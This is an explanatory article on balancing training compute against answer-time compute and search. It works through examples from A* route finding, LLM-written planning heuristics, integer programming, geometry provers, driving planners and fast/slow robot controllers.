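Developers can spread the cost of training over all later answers, but they pay for a chain of thought on every question. Redwood Research makes this point in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, adding that spending at answer time can grow only so far before AI becomes too expensive to be useful. The break-even calculation is the same as for trained route planners, so training a model to write shorter answers can pay off quickly for a popular chatbot, but perhaps never for a laboratory with a few thousand research problems.

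*Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), by the data company DatologyAI, measures how much shorter answers can save. Its researchers trained a model with 4 billion parameters on concise, carefully selected examples, so that it answers questions about images in about 30 tokens. Qwen3.5-4B, which has the same number of parameters, writes about 1,284. The computation per correct answer is roughly:

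2 × parameters × tokens per answer / accuracy

This gives 14.58 trillion operations for the Qwen model and 0.41 trillion for the concise one, a 35-fold difference, at accuracies of 70.4% and 69.1%. DatologyAI sells this kind of data selection, so it benefits from a large figure, and this one comes from a comparison with the most verbose rival. Compared with a model of the same size trained on the original, unselected data, the saving was 2.3-fold and accuracy was 14 points higher.

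Spending more computation at answer time is better than more training when tasks are rare or already within a model's reach. In *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, Epoch AI agrees with the philosopher Toby Ord that, for tasks a model can solve with more reasoning, that reasoning is often cheaper than more reinforcement learning. But training can also enable a model to solve tasks that no amount of answer-time computation would have solved. Epoch AI adds that the price of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly, so a long chain of thought that is expensive now may not stay expensive for long.

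Developers can also train a model for the search it will run. Ordinary training rewards a model for getting a single answer right. If the system will make 100 attempts and check each one, raising the chance of success per attempt from 50% to 90% barely helps, while raising it from 0.1% to 2% increases the overall chance from about 10% to 87%. Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Compute Aligned Training*, gave more weight in training to problems where the chance of success per attempt is low. On MATH, their version of the small model Mistral 7B got 13.5% right with one attempt, compared with 15.8% after ordinary training. With 64 attempts, it found at least one right answer to 67.6% of the problems, compared with 59.8% after ordinary training. The gain depends on a reliable checker to identify the right attempt. When the system took a majority vote instead, the best version of their training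 scored 26.2% and ordinary training scored 23.9%, a difference only slightly larger than the margin of error on each score.

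## How do working systems combine the two under a deadline?

A system with a fixed deadline needs an answer ready whether or not its search has finished, so its designers decide in advance which part produces the answer, which part checks it, and what happens if the slower part is late. Most working systems use one of the designs below, and some use several.

| Design | Where it appears | What a bad shortcut costs | What the system guarantees |
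|---|---|---|---|
| A shortcut decides what the search examines first | Route finding, integer programming | Time | The same as the search alone, if the search finishes |
| A shortcut removes options from the search | Planning with predicted intermediate goals | Time, and sometimes the answer | Valid answers, but possibly none |
| A shortcut proposes steps and an exact program checks them | Geometry proofs | Time | Correct answers, if the checker is correct |
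| A fast controller acts while a slower planner sets its goals | Robots, some driverless cars | A wrong movement | An action at every step |

Chess programs belong mostly in the first row, because the PUCT rule sends most simulations to the moves that a network rates highest.

### Searching the most promising route first

Best-first search keeps a list of places it could continue from, ranks them with a heuristic, and always continues from the top one. Suppose a van has to drive from its depot to a customer, and every route passes through one of three towns.

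| Town | Minutes from the depot | Minutes from the town to the customer | Estimate of those remaining minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 5 | 9 | 6 |

The best route goes through B and takes 7 minutes. The program starts with only the first and last columns of numbers and finds the real time from a town to the customer when it examines that town.

Greedy best-first search ranks towns by the estimate alone. It examines A first, finds the road to the customer, and stops with an 8-minute route.

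A*, which Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael published in 1968, adds the minutes already driven to the estimate. This gives A a score of 4, B a score of 7 and C a score of 11. The program examines A and adds the customer to the list with a score of 8. B's score is lower, so the program examines B next. This lowers the customer's score to 7, the lowest on the list, so the search ends without examining C.

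The 7-minute route is provably the best because none of the estimates is too high. Any route through C takes at least 11 minutes, so the program can safely ignore C.

If the estimate for C were 0 instead of 6, C's score would fall to 5. The program would examine C before B, find a useless 14-minute route, and still return the right answer. If the estimate for B were 5 instead of 3, B's score would rise to 9, and the program would stop with the 8-minute route through A. An estimate that is too low only slows the search, but one that is too high can make the program miss the best route. For road trips, the straight-line distance divided by the highest speed limit is never too high.

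A user in a hurry can trade some route quality for speed and still have a guarantee. If A*'s distance estimates are never too high, multiplying them by 1.2 usually makes it examine fewer places, and the route it returns is at most 20% longer than the best one. Learned estimates rarely come with proof that they are never too high, so a search that relies on them usually loses this guarantee.

### Heuristics and policies written by language models

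A language model can write the heuristic as an ordinary program. Chen, Zenn and colleagues (2025) did this in *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* for ten planning domains from a 2023 competition, most of which Corrêa and colleagues later used to test unaided language models. Three models each wrote ten versions of every program, and the team kept the version that did best on ten small problems and made no further use of the language models.

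The team asked for two kinds of program. A value function estimates how far a situation is from the goal and guides a greedy best-first search. A policy picks the next action directly, and the planner carries it out and runs the policy again until it reaches the goal. If a policy picked an illegal action, the planner substituted a random legal one, so every finished plan was valid.

Each domain had 90 test problems, and each problem had a limit of 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory. The table shows how many problems each method solved. LAMA is a strong general-purpose planner with hand-designed heuristics.

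| Domain | Policy | Search with value function | LAMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 90 | 33 | 61 |
| Transport | 90 | 55 | 66 |
| Spanner | 90 | 46 | 30 |
| Rovers | 12 | 32 | 67 |
| Sokoban | 0 | 32 | 40 |
| Floortile | 0 | 2 | 11 |
| All ten domains | 563 | 397 | 557 |

Chen and colleagues say that policies are faster on simpler problems and that search with value functions solves more complex ones. This is true only if "simpler" refers to a problem's structure rather than its size, because the policies solved every problem in six domains, including the largest, and the test problems had up to about 100 times as many objects as the practice ones.

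The likely explanation is that mistakes can be undone in Transport but not always in Sokoban. In Transport, a policy can deliver packages one after another, and no delivery blocks the next. In Sokoban, a box pushed into a corner stays there, so a policy that makes this move is stuck. A search can return to an earlier position it has saved and try another move.

The policies were fast, but they also produced worse plans. On several Transport problems, their plans had up to 100 times the cost of LAMA's. The programs sometimes randomly chose unnecessary actions that undid earlier ones.

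The team then combined the policy with value-guided search by giving the search a second list, containing the situations the policy recommended, and alternating between the lists. This raised the number of problems solved from 397 to 424, with gains in eight domains and a loss in Transport. A simpler combination solved 630. For each domain, it used either the policy alone or the combined search, whichever had scored higher on the small practice problems.

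These designs offer different guarantees. In a problem with a finite number of situations, the search will eventually find a plan if one exists. A value function could break this guarantee by giving a situation an infinite estimate, which would make the search discard it. The planner therefore replaces infinity with a large number, so the situation moves to the back of the list and the search can still reach it. A policy running alone may loop forever.

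A language model can also help during the search. The planner in *Inspire or Predict?* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) splits a large problem into ordered parts. To build a tower with A on B and B on C, for example, it has to put B on C first. If the classical planner runs out of time on one part, a language model either chooses among the legal actions or predicts an intermediate situation for the planner to aim for. Predicting intermediate situations worked better. The classical planner still fills in the steps, so every step is legal, but a badly chosen intermediate situation could lead it into a dead end.

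### Learned branching in integer programming

Integer programming finds the best whole-number values for quantities such as the number of trucks of each type a firm should run, subject to linear constraints. Exact solvers usually start by allowing fractions, which makes the problem much easier. If the best answer with fractions is 3 large trucks and 1.5 small ones, the solver then branches, splitting the problem into one case with at most one small truck and another with at least two.

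The solver solves each case with fractions allowed, and splits it again if necessary. A whole-number plan can never be worth more than the best fractional plan for the same case. If the solver already has a whole-number plan worth 20 from the first case, and the best fractional plan for the second case is worth 18, it can drop the second case.

Large problems may have thousands of fractional values, and the choice of which one to split on can enormously change the amount of work. Strong branching tests each candidate by partly solving the cases it would create, which leads to good choices but is very slow. In 2019 Maxime Gasse and colleagues trained a graph neural network to imitate those choices, and their system solved large problems faster than the hand-designed default rule in SCIP, a leading academic solver.

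A network that chooses which value the solver splits on can't make the final answer wrong, because the solver keeps both cases after every split. A bad choice only creates more cases to check. If time runs out, the solver still has a plan and a limit on how much better any other plan could be.

The network has to save more time than it takes to run. Gasse's network ran on a graphics processor, but most integer programming solvers run on ordinary processors. Prateek Gupta and colleagues addressed this in 2020 by running a large network once at the start of each problem and a much faster one at every later split.

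### Proposing points for geometry proofs

Solving geometry problems in the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students, often requires adding a point that isn't in the original figure. Suppose a triangle has AB = AC, and the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. Adding M, the midpoint of BC, creates triangles ABM and ACM. They have three pairs of equal sides, so they are congruent and the angles at B and C are equal.

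AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, uses two programs to solve geometry problems. A symbolic engine applies a fixed list of deduction rules and solves equations about angles and ratios until it finds nothing new. If it hasn't reached the goal, a language model trained on 100 million artificial problems proposes a new point to add to the diagram, and the engine runs again.

Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, tested whether this design needs the neural network by replacing it first with random choices and then with hand-written rules. The rules look for candidate points in special positions, such as the midpoint of a segment that happens to lie on an existing circle. The program finds these candidates by calculating coordinates, adds randomly chosen ones in up to six rounds,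 and reruns the engine. It makes thousands of these attempts per problem, using only ordinary processors.

| Method | Solved of 30 IMO problems | Solved of 409 olympiad-level problems |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic engine alone | 15 | – |
| AlphaGeometry (trained proposer) | 24 | 177 |
| Random points | 25 | 204 |
| Hand-written rules | 28 | 263 |

Duan and colleagues also rewrote the symbolic engine, cutting its average time on the IMO problems from 42.8 seconds to 1.75, while AlphaGeometry ran with its own slower engine. Random points with a fast engine therefore beat a trained network's points with a slow one. Nobody in this comparison tried the trained network with the fast engine, so we can't conclude that random points are better.

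The comparison between random points and hand-written rules is cleaner because both used the fast engine. On the set of 409 problems, with 2,048 attempts per problem, the random method scored 204 and the rules scored 263. Giving the random method four times as many attempts raised its score only to 218, so better proposals helped much more than the extra search.

Duan and colleagues report that newer learned systems, AlphaGeometry2 and TongGeometry, have solved all 30 IMO problems. AlphaGeometry2 also has a faster engine. *Seed-Prover* (2025) describes ByteDance's Seed-Geometry, which divides the work the same way. Its network can also write some long sequences of ruler-and-compass steps as single actions, which shortens its proposals.

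Training such a network may also take far less data than AlphaGeometry used. *Euclid-Omni* (2026) reports a system that solved 22 of the 30 problems after training on 100,000 artificial ones, a thousandth of AlphaGeometry's total. The fast engine with random points still solved more, although the two systems ran on different hardware.

In this design, a poor proposal only wastes time, because the engine accepts only what it can derive. This guarantee depends on the engine being correct. AlphaGeometry was originally reported to have solved 25 problems, but Duan and colleagues found an invalid step in its proof of a 2020 problem. The step relied on three points lying on a line, which the proof had never established. Duan's team had an IMO gold medallist check their own system's proofs by hand. SAT solvers have a stronger safeguard in their formally verified proof checkers.

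### Driving planners and the emergency brake

A geometry program can spend an hour and a half on a problem, but a driving planner has to produce a new path several times a second. A car at 50 kilometres an hour covers almost 14 metres every second.

Researchers often compare driving planners in nuPlan, a simulator built from recordings of real traffic. The planner controls one car, and other vehicles react to it. In each scene, the planner gets a score from 0 to 100 for safety, progress, comfort and obeying traffic rules. A serious failure, such as causing a collision, can reduce the score to zero. A companion benchmark, interPlan, adds rare situations such as crashed cars, construction zones and jaywalking pedestrians.

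*Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) combines two driving planners. PDM-Closed uses hand-written rules. At each step it simulates 15 candidate paths, one for each combination of five speeds and three sideways positions, and picks the best. FlowDrive is a neural network that generates a path from the traffic around the car. One version adds a selection step.

| Planner | Type | 1,118 ordinary scenes | 80 rare scenes |
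|---|---|---|---|
| FlowDrive | learned | 85.4 | 37.0 |
| PDM-Closed | rules | 92.1 | 41.2 |
| FlowDrive with selection step | hybrid | 93.0 | 44.1 |
| Mosaic | PDM-Closed and the FlowDrive hybrid | 94.2 | 54.1 |

At each step, Mosaic collects one path from each planner. A checking program rejects any path that it predicts will cause a collision within two seconds, and a scoring formula picks the best remaining path. If the checker rejects both paths, the car brakes hard in a straight line. This happened in 0.12% of steps.

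The improvement in safety came from the new checker. Each planner caused 25 collisions when it ran alone with its original safety check, and Mosaic caused 16. But with the new checker, the FlowDrive hybrid alone caused 15 and PDM-Closed alone caused 17, so combining them didn't prevent any more. Without any checker, the combination caused 40. The new checker works at all speeds, while the original ones worked only below 18 kilometres an hour. It also brakes about twice as hard, stopping a car from 50 kilometres an hour in about 12 metres instead of 24.

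Combining the planners improved driving in rare scenes. Mosaic chose between them at every step and scored 54, while using whichever planner was better on average for each type of scene would have scored about 50. In the ten scenes with crashed cars ahead, each planner scored zero on its own and Mosaic scored 29.8.

The checker cannot fully guarantee safety, because it assumes that every other vehicle keeps its current speed and direction. Le Large and colleagues attribute four of the 16 remaining collisions to this forecast and to errors in the recorded data, and ten to scenes where no planner could have avoided a collision.

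### Better rules against a better network

PDM-Closed is a weak baseline in rare scenes. Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026) point out in *RAD-LAD* that it plans its possible routes once, at the start, and can't change lanes. Their planner, RAD, recalculates the routes at every step, considers neighbouring lanes, favours progress towards the destination, and relaxes some traffic rules when the road is blocked. It also tries typical paths taken from recordings of human driving. RAD scored 72 on interPlan, compared with 42 for PDM-Closed and 54 for Mosaic, even though Mosaic includes a neural network.

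The team then added a learned planner, LAD, which uses a small language model with 600 million parameters. The combination scored 74 on interPlan. The new rules added 30 points and the learned planner added 2. On ordinary scenes, RAD scored 92.31 and the combination scored 92.35.

LAD meets a deadline by using a special token that makes the model output a path. The system can insert this token at any moment. If time is short, it inserts the token right after the description of the scene and gets a path from a single forward pass. If there is more time, the model writes some text first.

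| What LAD does | Time | Distance covered at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Path only | 43 ms | 0.6 m |
| Up to 10 tokens of text, then the path | 102 ms | 1.4 m |
| Up to 40 tokens of text, then the path | 222 ms | 3.1 m |

These times come from a workstation graphics processor, not a car's computer. While driving, the model only fills in two blanks in a fixed sentence, one for the type of scene and one for the current manoeuvre. Ghosh and colleagues say that this text improves planning, but the experiments they report vary the training data, so they show that learning to describe driving helps. They do not show that writing the description while driving improves planning.

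The ranking of planners also depends on how the other vehicles behave. In most nuPlan tests, a simple car-following formula controls them. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replaces the formula with a neural network trained to imitate real traffic, so the other cars give way and change lanes more like human drivers. The table shows scores on a set of hard scenes.

| Planner | Type | Formula-driven traffic | Learned traffic |
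|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | rules | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| PDM-Hybrid | rules with learned adjustments | 76.1 | 67.4 |
| PlanTF | learned | 60.3 | 73.4 |
| Diffusion-Planner | learned | 68.8 | 75.7 |

Both learned planners overtook the rule-based one. In a random selection of scenes, PDM-Closed stayed ahead of Diffusion-Planner, by 90.6 to 88.5.

The old test probably favoured PDM-Closed, which creates its candidate paths with the same car-following formula the test uses. The new test may similarly favour learned planners, because they and the simulated traffic both learned from recorded driving. The hard scenes are also biased against PDM-Closed, because they were selected based on where it fails. Peng and colleagues didn't test RAD, which came out later and fixes many of those failures. All of these comparisons took place in simulation.

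### Fast and slow networks in robots

A robot's hand needs new commands far more often than a large model can produce them. *Helix*, a page by the humanoid robot company Figure, describes a tradeoff between vision-language models (language models that also take in images), which are general but slow, and robot control networks, which are fast but narrow. Figure runs one of each. According to *Leap-VLA* (2026), the slow model in Helix has 7 billion parameters and updates 7 to 9 times a second, while the fast one has 80 million and updates 200 times a second. The slow model sends its output to the fast one as a single list of numbers, and the fast one issues 22 to 29 commands for each list.

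Other designs use different rates. Zhang (2026), in *When to Ask for Help*, compares several of them.

| System | Slow updates per second | Fast updates per second |
|---|---|---|
| Helix | 7–9 | 200 |
| Helix 02 | not stated | 200, plus 1,000 for balance |
| Hume | 4 | 90 |
| Fast-in-Slow | about 5.5 | 21.9 |

Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a newer system with a third network that keeps the robot balanced. This network has 10 million parameters and learned from over 1,000 hours of human movement data. In the main demonstration, a robot unloads and reloads a dishwasher without human help in a four-minute sequence of 61 actions. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* notes that the company gave no error rates and didn't say how many attempts the video took. The dishes were plastic, and it is unclear how well the robot would perform in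 a different kitchen. No outside group has published a test of these abilities.

Some driverless-car systems use a similar arrangement. Tsinghua University and the Chinese carmaker Li Auto pair their vision-language model, DriveVLM, with a conventional driving system. Ghosh and colleagues list DriveVLM's response time as 410 milliseconds on a chip designed for cars. A car at 50 kilometres an hour travels 5.7 metres in that time, so the conventional system has to handle anything sudden.

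In most of these pairings, the slow part is a bigger neural network. Unless it writes out reasoning or compares several options, it is still a shortcut that uses more compute, and it doesn't provide the guarantees of a search.

### When the slow model's advice is out of date

The slow model's message describes the world as it was when the model started working. If a cup is sliding across a table at half a metre a second and the message is an eighth of a second old, the cup has moved about 6 centimetres. *Decoupled Asynchronous System for Humanoids (DASH)* (2026) reports that developers typically train and run the slow and fast models in step, and rarely measure how old the message is when the fast model uses it. The fast network in *Leap-VLA* receives the message's age as an input, so it can learn to rely less on older messages.

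Calling the slow model more often keeps its messages fresh but takes time. Zhang calculates the best interval for a simple case. Suppose a robot has a probability p of getting stuck at each step and stays stuck until the next call to the slow model. If a call costs c, each stuck step costs w, and the robot makes a call every k steps, the average cost per step is about:

c/k + w × p × k/2

The loss is lowest when k = √(2c/(w × p)). If a call counts as much as two stuck steps and the robot gets stuck at 1% of steps, the best interval is 20 steps, with an average loss of 0.2. Calling twice or half as often raises the loss only to 0.25, so a roughly right fixed interval does almost as well as the best one. A system that decides when to call, using something like the value of computation, does better only if some moments are much riskier than others.

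Timing hardly matters in Fast-in-Slow. Zhang measured 52 milliseconds for one update of its slow part and 55 for one action of its fast part. More frequent messages from the slow part brought no measurable benefit over gaps of up to eight steps, while longer gaps cut the average time per action by more than half.

The slow model can also make things worse. In a simulated test, Zhang used one model with 7 billion parameters to control a robot arm and another to rewrite the instructions when the arm seemed to be in trouble. The arm succeeded in 58% of attempts without rewriting and 43% with it. On a second set of tasks, rewriting lowered success by 42 percentage points. Changing how often the slow model was called didn't help, because the calls came at sensible moments but the new instructions were bad. When the system could undo a rewrite that wasn't helping, it succeeded in 48 of 100 attempts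 on the second set, the same as the fast model alone.
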